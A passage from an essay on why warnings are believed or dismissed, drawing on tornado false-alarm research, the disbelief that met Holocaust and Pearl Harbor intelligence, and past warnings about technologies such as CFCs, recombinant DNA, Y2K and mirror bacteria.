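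A newer experiment, *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), separated false alarms from misses. People in the UK played ten rounds, each representing a season. At the start of each round, they received 500 points and a forecast, which included a warning if it put the chance of extreme weather at 60% or more. They then stated how much they would pay for complete protection. For the first nine rounds, one group got accurate forecasts, and about 28% of its warnings were false alarms. A second group got forecasts that exaggerated the danger, and about 57% of its warnings were false alarms. A third group got forecasts that understated the danger and often failed to warn of extreme weather.

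Players who had experienced more false alarms offered less for protection when they received a warning. Those who had experienced more misses offered more, whether or not they received a warning. The stated probability affected offers much more than either kind of error did, so players with an unreliable forecaster still paid attention to its numbers. However, they had no other source to consult and could lose only points that counted towards a payment.

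### False alarms and real tornadoes

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a higher false alarm ratio. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%, depending on how they measured the ratio.

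Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, so the deaths could have another cause, such as poor radar coverage. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, found that better radar coverage goes with both a higher detection rate and fewer false alarms. Places with many false alarms may therefore also get worse warnings. Simmons and Sutter controlled for warning lead time, which only partly addresses this problem.

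For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of 17 weather events, and asked people what they had done. They completed 804 interviews. In counties where the false alarm ratio over the previous three years was 10 percentage points higher, people had about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

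This was the first direct evidence linking the official ratio to behaviour, but Trainor and colleagues urged caution. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part. Everyone interviewed about the same event had the same county ratio, so the comparison depends on 17 places rather than 804 independent cases. Those places also differed in other ways. A violent tornado struck some of them, but none struck Tulsa or Denver.

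Lim and colleagues used a larger sample and found no such effect. In their surveys, a county's ratio over five years did not predict whether its residents reported acting. Taking the published standard errors at face value, a ratio 10 points higher would lower the odds of acting by about 6% at most, and might raise them. These results count against an effect as large as the one in the telephone interviews.

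### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Sabrina Jauernic and Matthew van den Broeke (2017), for example, asked students in Nebraska how often they thought tornado warnings were false, instead of using official records.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | When false alarms were higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
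| Trainor and colleagues | Official county ratio | Reported action | Less action |
| | Residents' estimates | Reported action | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Official county ratio | Reported action | No clear difference |
| | Residents' estimates | Reported action | More action |
| Jauernic and van den Broeke | Students' estimates | Seeking shelter | Less sheltering |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Rate set by experimenters | Choices in a game | Less compliance |
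| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues | Rate set by experimenters | Payment in a game | Less paid after a warning |

Official false alarm ratios and residents' estimates of them are almost unrelated. In the southeastern surveys, the official county ratio averaged about 87%, but residents estimated 39%, and the correlation between the two was close to zero. In the telephone interviews, nearly two thirds of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official ratio was above 50% in most of their areas.

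Residents may define a false alarm differently from the official record. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, including a few who thought that forecasters had lied. Someone who sees a wrecked barn in the next county may decide that the warning was right even if the official record counts it as false. In *False alarms and close calls* (2007), Lindsey Barnes and colleagues argue that the official false alarm ratio misrepresents how many real false alarms there are.

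People could still learn from false alarms even if they can't say how often they happen, just as the students in Hertwig's experiments learned about risks by clicking buttons. This would explain how the official false alarm ratio could affect what residents do without affecting their estimates, but differences between counties would also explain it.

People who perceived more false alarms were more likely to act on warnings, but the false alarms probably didn't cause this. People who often take shelter have more chances to discover that a warning was false. People who thought alerts were accurate were also more likely to act. Perceived accuracy and perceived false alarms should be near opposites, but they were almost uncorrelated. Some respondents may not have had a clear idea of either.

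Official false alarm ratios also varied little in the southeastern surveys. About 30% of the participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. If people lose interest after the first few false alarms, comparing counties with ratios of 80% and 100% would not show the effect.

People's predictions about their own behaviour are more hopeful. In the same surveys, 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. Respondents also reported much more relief after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. People tend to describe themselves as prudent, so these answers are weaker evidence than records of what they did.

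The evidence suggests that false alarms can reduce response, but the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain and probably modest. Some reduction would also be reasonable. If the false alarm ratio rises from 75% to 87.5%, the chance that a warning is right halves, from 25% to 12.5%, and a resident who finds sheltering disruptive has more reason not to do it.

The studies also lead to different advice. Lim and colleagues recommend that undecided forecasters issue the warning. Simmons and Sutter calculated that reducing false alarms saves about as many lives as warning earlier, so accepting more false alarms to give earlier warnings, or the reverse, would not reduce casualties. But Simmons told a reporter that he saw merit in reducing false alarms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

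### From tornadoes to unprecedented harms

The Weather Service has a long record of similar warnings, unlike someone who warns of a first catastrophe. But residents hardly knew this record, so their trust must have come mostly from other sources. In the telephone interviews, people who trusted their local weather providers more thought false alarms were rarer, regardless of the official false alarm ratio.

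People probably try to confirm warnings about new technologies, because they do so with all kinds of warnings. Residents warned of a storm can look at the sky, but people warned about a new technology can usually only look at how others are reacting. If others seem calm, that may reassure them even if none of those others has looked into the danger.

Probabilities may also help less when a disaster is unprecedented, because nobody can check them against similar past cases, as a forecaster can when she compares a 20% chance of freezing with what happened on many similar nights. Giving a probability for such a disaster still shows hearers that the speaker is not certain.

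Warnings may also lose credibility when the harm is slow to arrive. Black and Ashley (2011) describe earlier work by Simmons and Sutter in which tornado warnings reduced deaths most when they came 10 to 15 minutes ahead. With more notice than that, deaths were higher than with no warning at all, possibly because people concluded that a tornado that hadn't arrived was not coming. This explanation is speculative, but the same problem could affect warnings about a technology, which may have to remain credible for decades. If such a warning gives no date, critics can call it false every year that the harm doesn't occur, and supporters can always reply that it may still occur.

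Two false alarms about rarer events are more relevant to warnings about unprecedented harms. In the first, Iben Browning, a business consultant without training in seismology, predicted an even chance of a major earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, around 3 December 1990. Seismologists rejected the prediction, but schools closed and reporters came to wait for the earthquake. It did not happen. Erwin Atwood and Ann Marie Major surveyed residents before and after the date. Trainor and colleagues list this survey among the studies in which false alarms had little influence on how people saw later warnings.

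In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to correct the message. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed tweets from that morning. During the alert, people tried to find out whether it was genuine. After the correction, they expressed more distrust of the authorities and complained that they had not known what to do. No second missile alert followed, so nobody knows whether people would have ignored one.

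Neither case shows whether one speaker's false alarm makes another speaker less credible. The Weather Service issues every official tornado warning in the United States, so its mistakes count against its own later warnings. Warnings about a technology come from many people with different evidence, and one scientist's mistake should count against another only to the extent that they relied on the same data or reasoning. The tornado studies can't show whether people make that distinction, for example when they accuse AI companies of crying wolf.

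## Historical cases: extreme reports that officials did not believe

During the Second World War, Allied officials received reports that Germany was murdering the Jews of Europe. Some did not believe them, and others believed them but did little. Historians can use cables, memoirs and interviews from such cases to study how officials responded to real reports of something unprecedented.

Officials may ignore an extreme report because they can't imagine what it describes, because they distrust the people who brought it, or because they believe it but see no response they are willing to make. A more vivid account might help officials who can't picture the danger, but it wouldn't help those who think the messenger is lying.

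### Karski and Frankfurter

Jan Karski was a courier for the Polish underground. According to PBS's *Against Mind and Heart* (2023), he entered the Warsaw ghetto twice and saw a transit camp at Izbica before travelling to the West to describe the killing. In mid-1943 he met Felix Frankfurter, a Jewish US Supreme Court justice who advised President Roosevelt.

Karski gave the fullest version of their conversation in the *Jan Karski audio interview*. He spoke to Frankfurter for about twenty minutes. Frankfurter paced the room, sat down and told him, "I am unable to believe what you told me." The Polish ambassador, a friend of Frankfurter's, told him he could not call Karski a liar to his face. Frankfurter answered, "I did not say that this young man is lying," and explained that he had said only that he was unable to believe him.

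These words come from Karski, who told the story many years later, and they vary a little between accounts. In Power Line's *Jan Karski’s message* (2014), which draws on what Karski told the historian Walter Laqueur, Frankfurter says, "I don't believe you," but he still distinguishes this from calling Karski a liar. A 1943 document is consistent with that distinction. In the Polish History Museum's *An Account of Karski’s Conversation with President Roosevelt*, Karski names Frankfurter among those who encouraged Roosevelt to look at Karski's material, which Frankfurter would hardly have done for a man he thought a liar. However, the material covered all of occupied Poland, so the recommendation doesn't show that Frankfurter had come to believe the part about the Jews.

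Frankfurter had more evidence than Karski's word, which he could rationally have thought mistaken even if he trusted Karski. In *The Terrible Secret*, Laqueur follows news of the killings from June 1941 to December 1942, when the Allies confirmed them in a joint declaration. He found that word spread soon after the killings began and that few officials deliberately suppressed it. Frankfurter's own government had publicly accepted that the murders were real about half a year before he met Karski. His answer therefore looks more like a failure of imagination than a judgment that the evidence was weak.

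Karski gave the same explanation. In Facing History & Ourselves' *The Difference between Knowing and Believing*, he says that people did not believe him or earlier witnesses because the facts were "beyond the human imagination". He told the filmmaker Claude Lanzmann in 1978 that people's minds can work only with what their surroundings, books and knowledge have put into them, and that this crime had no precedent (Polish History Museum, *Claude Lanzmann Shoah Collection, Interview with Jan Karski (part 10)*). Karski was guessing at what his listeners had thought, and he was open about the limits of his memory. When Lanzmann asked how several American bishops had reacted, Karski said he could not recall their comments and did not want to lie.

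### The legacy of earlier propaganda

Distrust of the source is easier to document, because some officials put it in writing. In August 1942 the American ambassador to Switzerland forwarded reports of a German plan to kill 4 million people by chemical means. According to Time's *Writing About the Unspeakable*, he added that Washington should regard the reports as a "wild rumor inspired by Jewish fears". In 1944 Rudolf Vrba and Alfred Wetzler escaped from Auschwitz and wrote a detailed report on it. PBS recounts that a British official responded with a remark about "usual Jewish exaggeration".

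Both officials discounted the evidence because it came from the people under attack. Victims may exaggerate to get help, but they are also in the best position to know what is happening, and few witnesses have no stake in the matter.

Officials also remembered the propaganda of the First World War. The journalist Andrew Nagorski describes a meeting in London at which Lord Selborne, a British minister, recalled to Karski the rumours from that war about German soldiers crushing the skulls of Belgian babies. Selborne said the British had known the rumours were false but had let them spread because they were good for morale. He then encouraged Karski to talk to newspaper editors, and Karski concluded that Selborne took his report for more useful propaganda. If so, Selborne had some reason to, because he knew that unreliable sources often produce atrocity stories in wartime. Bovens and Hartmann's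 model represents this situation with a high *a*.

American editors had similar memories. In *Assault on History, Insult to Truth*, the historian Deborah Lipstadt (1994) writes that most editors and reporters found the story literally beyond belief. Her earlier book *Beyond Belief* examines how the American press covered the persecution of the Jews, and a summary of it in History in the Margins' *From the Archives* (2023) describes the legacy of the First World War as the most critical barrier to belief she identified. Distrust and lack of imagination are hard to separate here, because an editor who remembered the invented stories could dismiss any new one he could not picture as another invention.

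The old propaganda about Belgium should have counted for less as new reports arrived. These came from Polish couriers, escaped prisoners and a German industrialist who passed information to Switzerland. None of these sources had invented the Belgian stories, and they were not all repeating one another, so a reader who still rejected all their reports in 1943 was wrongly treating them as one unreliable witness.

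### Believing in the killing and believing in its scale

Arthur Koestler, a Hungarian-born writer living in London, argued in *The Nightmare That Is a Reality* (1944) that belief is a matter of degree. He wrote that people can sincerely say they know something while it feels less real to them than the inkpot on their table. He thought distance weakens this sense of reality, and so does scale, because "Statistics don't bleed". He had lectured to British troops for three years and found that he could convince them for an hour, but their disbelief returned within a week.

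His lectures may have failed both to make the murders credible and to keep them in listeners' minds. His evidence was also anecdotal. An American journalist had told him that nine out of ten Americans dismissed Nazi atrocities as propaganda lies, but published polls found less disbelief. In early 1943 Gallup asked Americans whether reports that two million Jews had been killed in Europe were true or just a rumour. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Policy During WWII*, 47% said true, 29% said rumour and 24% had no opinion. By the end of 1944 about three quarters believed the reports of mass murder (Gallup, *Three out of every four Americans think mass murder stories by Germans are true*, 1944).

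Far fewer people grasped the scale. Greene and Newport (2018), in *American Public Opinion and the Holocaust*, report that in November 1944 just under a quarter of respondents thought the Germans had murdered more than a million people in concentration camps, while 36% thought the number was 100,000 or fewer. By then, the Germans and their collaborators had murdered well over 5 million Jews.

The two polls are hard to compare. In 1943, interviewers supplied a figure of two million Jews killed in Europe, and nearly half of Americans accepted it. In 1944, people had to supply their own number, and the question was only about camp victims. Some of the low guesses probably came from people who had no figure to start from, rather than people who had heard the true one and rejected it. The percentages are also rough. Welch explains in *American Opinion Toward Jews During the Nazi Era* that pollsters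 at the time used quota samples, in which interviewers choose whom to question as long as they find enough people of each type.

True reports also contained errors. Koestler wrote that the Germans were killing people with hot steam and electrocution, when they mostly used gas and guns. Vrba and Wetzler's figures were somewhat too high, according to Birkbeck's *The Allies and the Holocaust*. Readers who noticed these mistakes had reason to doubt the details but not to reject the whole report, since honest witnesses often get details wrong.

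### Officials who believed and did not act

The Jewish leaders Karski met in America seem to have believed him. He recalled that they asked practical questions about sending money, medicine, food and passports. The Jewish leaders in Warsaw had also wanted the Allies to bomb German towns in open retaliation and to take reprisals against German prisoners. Nobody Karski spoke to, Jewish or not, would accept the reprisals.

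Some officials heard little from Karski about the Jews. He told Lanzmann, in part 8 of the *Claude Lanzmann Shoah Collection* interview, that his own main concern was Poland's future and that he suspected some ministers of seeing him only out of courtesy. Roosevelt heard about both Poland and the Jews and, according to Power Line, replied, "Tell your nation we shall win the war."

In April 1943, four months after the Allies publicly confirmed the murders, American and British delegates met in Bermuda to discuss refugees. After 12 days they had no concrete plan for rescue. The Americans refused to admit more refugees, and the British would not discuss opening Palestine. Because both governments had already acknowledged the killing, their position is better evidence of unwillingness than of disbelief. Greene and Newport report that in November 1938, before the mass murder began, 94% of Americans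 already disapproved of how the Nazis treated Jews, but 72% opposed letting more Jewish exiles into the country.

Officials had options besides reprisals and waiting for victory. Campaigners suggested carrying refugees on supply ships returning empty from Europe. In January 1944, with Congress likely to pass a resolution on rescue, Roosevelt created the War Refugee Board. The Jewish Virtual Library credits the board with saving more than 200,000 lives. Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury Secretary who persuaded Roosevelt to create it, doubted that he could have succeeded six months earlier. The Allies had known about the murders for more than a year when the board was created, so political pressure seems to have mattered more than new evidence. Lipstadt told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that she could understand the journalists' scepticism but not their indifference.

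### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

Officials failed to anticipate Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 for a different reason. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals, which are clues to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading clues around them. American codebreakers had read a Japanese message from September 1941 that asked the consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in each part of the harbour. After the attack, this looked like a request for targets, but at the time Tokyo was also asking about ships in Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast. Analysts could reasonably think Japan was almost as likely to send such a message without a plan to attack Hawaii as with one, so the message had a low likelihood ratio.

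Stronger signals pointed to Southeast Asia. On 27 November the Navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" that named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo among the likely targets. Japan attacked all three that December, so the warning was mostly right. In Hawaii, the Army commander prepared for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so they would be easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

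American officials had imagined an air raid on Pearl Harbor. In January 1941 Navy Secretary Frank Knox wrote that a war with Japan could easily begin with one, and in March two commanders in Hawaii described a dawn attack from aircraft carriers. Distrust played a small part in one case, when the American embassy in Tokyo passed on a rumour of such an attack from a Peruvian diplomat and naval intelligence told the fleet that it did not believe it. Limited resources also mattered, because Admiral Husband Kimmel had too few patrol planes to search the ocean in every direction each day. But Wohlstetter's explanation has the best support, since officials believed that war was coming and mostly expected it somewhere else.

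### September 11 and the "failure of imagination"

A few people had imagined the danger before the attacks of September 2001, but nobody was responsible for following up the idea. On 6 August 2001 President George W. Bush received a briefing headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", so his officials could plainly imagine an attack. Air defence planners had held exercises in which hijackers used an airliner as a weapon, though they assumed that the plane would come from abroad. The documents therefore only partly support the 9/11 Commission's conclusion in 2004 that the most important failure was one of imagination. The Commission made a stronger case that the intelligence agencies had never systematically analysed how such an attack might happen or what signs would precede it.

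Distrust again played a minor part in how officials responded to warnings before the September 11 attacks. In the summer of 2001, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wondered whether Osama bin Laden was testing American reactions, and the director of the CIA replied that the reporting was convincing. There is more evidence that officials lacked an acceptable response. They told the 9/11 Commission that neither Congress nor the public would have backed an invasion of Afghanistan before the attacks. The Commission blamed failures of policy, capabilities and management as well as imagination, but people who quote it on imagination often leave out the other three.

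### The gap between warning and response

Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures will recur whatever agencies do. He thought that in the best-known cases, the leaders who received the intelligence usually made the worst mistakes, rather than the people who collected it. Every remedy also has drawbacks. If analysts always report the worst case, for example, leaders get so many false alarms that they stop listening.

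In May 1973 the Israeli army's chief of staff feared an Egyptian attack and ordered a costly partial mobilisation, against the advice of military intelligence. No attack came. In October the intelligence chief again thought war unlikely, and he was probably more persuasive because he had been right in May. Israel did not call up most of its reserves until the day Egypt and Syria attacked.

Alexander George and Jane Holl studied warnings of wars and massacres in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997). They argued that better warnings don't guarantee a better response, partly because leaders who take a warning seriously may have to make decisions they would rather avoid. This gives them a motive to find the warning unconvincing. Officials who seem not to believe a warning may therefore doubt it because they have no acceptable response, and cables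 and minutes will usually record only the doubts.

In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, cabled New York about an informant who described hidden weapons and suspected a plan to exterminate the Tutsi. Dallaire wanted to seize the weapons, though he admitted that the informant might be setting a trap. UN officials forbade the raid but told him to take the information to Rwanda's president and three Western embassies, so they probably did not think it worthless. Their reply shows that they mainly wanted to avoid using force, three months after eighteen American soldiers had died in a battle in Somalia.

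Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto object in *Warning about War* (2020) to putting all the blame on the people who receive warnings. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, and argue that its success depends on its content, the political situation and the relationship between the source and the recipient. Officials are more likely to accept a warning from someone they know and trust, especially if it is specific and they can act on it. Karski had few of these advantages. He was a stranger to Frankfurter and Roosevelt, his government had its own interests in the war, and he brought requests that nobody would grant.

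### Hindsight and the choice of cases

*Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, showed why signals look clearer afterwards. People read a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In another experiment, people asked to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome still rated the reported outcome as too likely. They also thought the facts pointing to it were more relevant. A historian who knows about Pearl Harbor is likely to read the message to the Honolulu consulate in the same way.

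Historians also chose these cases because the reports proved true. If an office rightly dismisses 99 false reports and wrongly dismisses one true report, only the true report is likely to lead to an inquiry, so these cases can't show whether officials are generally too sceptical.

Officials sometimes believe extreme reports that are false. In October 1990 a Kuwaiti girl told members of Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story when he argued for war. She later turned out to be the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington, and investigators found no good evidence that the mass killing had happened. An official who treated her story the way Selborne seems to have treated Karski's would have judged it correctly.

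A fairer study would start with every extreme report that reached one office over several years. Readers who did not know the outcomes would rate each report's credibility, and researchers would then check which were true and which the officials had believed. This would be difficult even for a single embassy, because officials seldom file the rumours they dismiss where researchers could count them.

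## The record of warnings about new technologies

People who warn about a technology usually publish their reasons, so historians can find these warnings more easily than the rumours that reached an embassy. Seven well-known warnings made between 1940 and 2024 show that it is often harder to say whether such warnings were right.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a secret memorandum warning the British government that a "super-bomb" was possible. Most physicists thought a bomb would need tonnes of ordinary uranium. Frisch and Peierls calculated that it would need only about 600 grams of separated uranium-235, a rare form that splits easily. They had no evidence that Germany was building such a bomb, but German physicists could do the same calculation from published data.

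A committee of British physicists began work within weeks, and in July 1941 it concluded that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, received the British findings and locked them in his safe. In August Mark Oliphant, who had passed the original memorandum to the British government, flew to the United States and found that Briggs had not shown them to his committee. Oliphant lobbied other American physicists, and in October President Roosevelt approved a much larger effort. The first bomb exploded in July 1945.

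Frisch and Peierls were right that a bomb was possible, but it needs closer to 50 kilograms of uranium-235, about 80 times their figure. Germany never came close to building one, so their memorandum's warning about the Germans counts as a false alarm.

The warning that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere came from within the project to build it. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to a small group of physicists in Berkeley that the heat of a nuclear explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to keep the reaction spreading. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to cross the country to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe soon calculated that the hot air would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it.

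Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the full calculation only in 1946, a year after the first test. They agreed with Bethe, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Compton later said that the physicists would have stopped if the risk had exceeded about three in a million, though Bethe denied that anyone had used such a figure. The physicists took the warning seriously enough to check it, and then had good reason to reject it. A few people who understood the mechanism could check it in weeks, but they also wanted to build the bomb, and no outsider reviewed their work before the test.

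### Ozone and recombinant DNA

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in June 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans and refrigerators because the gases hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland reasoned that CFCs would therefore survive until they drifted into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and free chlorine that destroys ozone. James Lovelock had already measured CFCs building up in the air, but nobody had observed any loss of ozone.

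Many atmospheric scientists accepted the chemistry quickly. The US National Academy of Sciences supported it in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Manufacturers argued that the theory was unproven, and in the early 1980s newer models predicted smaller ozone losses, which made the problem seem less urgent. In 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40%. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs, in September 1987, 13 years after the warning.

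Molina and Rowland had expected a gradual loss of ozone around the world. They did not predict the hole over Antarctica, which depends on reactions on the surface of polar cloud particles that no model then included. The details of their warning were indeed uncertain, but anyone who discounted it for that reason would have been wrong about the danger.

Biologists warned about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, before it had hurt anyone. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone some of these experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. They worried because the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, has relatives that live in the human gut. Most laboratories seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules,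 with stricter rules for experiments they judged riskier.

Researchers then tested the danger. In 1979 a group that had put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria found that the bacteria rarely or never infected mice, although the virus infected them easily. The American government relaxed its rules, and Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists had done countless experiments without a reported incident. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later thought the letter was a mistake. But the pause lasted only months, and it gave biologists time to find out whether the risk was serious.

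### Grey goo, the year 2000 and mirror life

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, described a more extreme danger in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined a microscopic machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds, with each copy doing the same. After ten hours there would be 68 billion machines, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth if they found enough material. People called the result "grey goo". Drexler's evidence was this arithmetic and the fact that bacteria already copy themselves.

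The warning that self-copying nanomachines could spread out of control reached a wide audience in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about it in *Wired*. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology in 2004 and found no evidence that such machines were possible in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about whether tiny particles were toxic. That same year Eric Drexler, who had given the original warning, changed his mind about how the harm was most likely to happen. He and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, so a runaway accident was unlikely, though someone might build such a machine on purpose. Nobody has built one, so the original warning remains untested.

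The year 2000 problem, in contrast, had a known date and a testable mechanism. Many programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. A company could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. Programmers had known about the problem for decades, but few managers paid attention until the 1990s, after articles such as Peter de Jager's "Doomsday 2000" (1993). Businesses and governments spent an estimated $300 billion on repairs, about a third of it in the United States.

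Little went wrong when computer clocks reached the year 2000. A British hospital computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and so underestimated their chance of having a child with Down's syndrome, but power grids and banks kept working. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending on preparations was wasted, since countries and small businesses that had done little also had few serious failures. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries and businesses depended less on old software and received updates that larger customers had paid for. Both may be right, because it was worth repairing a bank's central computer but probably not checking every office machine.

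The newest of the seven warnings concerns mirror life. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a bacterium made entirely from the reversed forms might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and have few natural predators. They thought building one was at least a decade away, and asked researchers and funders not to try. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell, so she was speaking against her own interest.

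The warning about mirror bacteria had an unusually quick effect. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss limits on the research, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. Ting Zhu, who builds mirror-image molecules in China, argued in *Nature* that the danger was remote and that broad restrictions could block useful medicines. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among its reasons for the Doomsday Clock setting and said the world still had no plan for it. The response so far shows that scientists can find such a warning credible, but it doesn't show that the warning is true, because nobody has made a mirror bacterium.

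Across these cases, people tended to respond more quickly when they could check the mechanism themselves and when they had little to lose. Few biologists had built a career on mirror cells, whereas the CFC industry was large. But people remember these seven cases because they were dramatic or influential, so nobody can use them to calculate how often warnings are right.

### Attempts to count

The best-known collection of past warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001. It covers 14 hazards and dates the first credible warning about each. For example, it dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896, the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898 and the first signal for action on CFCs to 1974. A second volume followed in 2013 with 20 case studies, according to The Nature Institute. Most of the cases in both volumes are warnings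 that were not acted on in time, though PreventionWeb notes that five stories in the second show the benefits of responding quickly.

The agency chose its cases to show the harm caused by delay, so, like the wartime intelligence failures, they don't show how many equally credible warnings turned out to be false alarms. Without that count, neither side can settle the dispute over the precautionary principle, the policy of acting before proof of harm is complete. The Cambridge Network reports that critics call the principle a blunt instrument for bludgeoning new technologies. The agency's chapter on the dispute, *More or less precaution?*, attributes much of the opposition to vested interests and to scientists who wait for very strong evidence.

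The editors of the first volume had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable, so Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for some. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books, several of them by critics of regulation. *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) gives an early version of the results, and *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner), in the agency's second volume, gives a fuller account.

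Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted on it and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. They relied mainly on reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization. Only four of the 88 cases met these criteria.

| Category | Why a case belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence shows a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
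| "The jury is still out" | Scientists dispute the evidence or lack enough | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | No regulator acted | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The same thing poses another risk | Nuclear power |
| Risk trade-off | The precaution would create a new risk | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | A regulator acted, and the risk did not exist | Swine flu in 1976 |

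About a third of the cases fell into each of the first two categories. Besides swine flu, the confirmed false alarms were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

In January 1976, a new swine flu virus infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the strain that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and scientists believed that every new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford's experts unanimously backed vaccinating the whole country. The epidemic never came, and in December, after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, the government suspended the programme because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease.

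Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong even with hindsight, and the expected-cost rule supports them up to a point. The programme's budget was $135 million, and the 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, it was worth buying as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about 4%. This calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects and the lawsuits, which cost the government roughly another $100 million. It also leaves out one adviser's cheaper proposal to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. His committee never properly discussed the idea, apparently because others thought distribution would take too long. Evidence against the danger also emerged later, when British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers and only four developed even minor symptoms.

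### Objections to the audit

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their numbers support a narrower claim, that critics of regulation have used the label "false alarm" carelessly. Those critics had good reason to pick their best examples, yet about a third of the examples involved real risks.

The count of four false alarms depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine because of a small, mistaken study believed a false warning, and vaccination rates in Britain fell. The case doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulators, but an estimate of how often warnings are false would need to include it. The share of false alarms also depends on whether undecided cases are included in the total. If Hansen and Tickner had left them out and compared only the confirmed false alarms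 with the roughly 30 real risks, false alarms would make up about 12% of the total rather than under 5%. It is also harder to prove that something is harmless than to prove that it does some harm, so a false alarm can remain classed as undecided for decades.

Sorting warnings into true and false also hides exaggeration. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged sensitive forests, such as spruce and fir at high altitudes in the eastern United States. But a 1996 US government assessment found no known damage to most forests, so a warning that acid rain would destroy forests in general would have been badly wrong.

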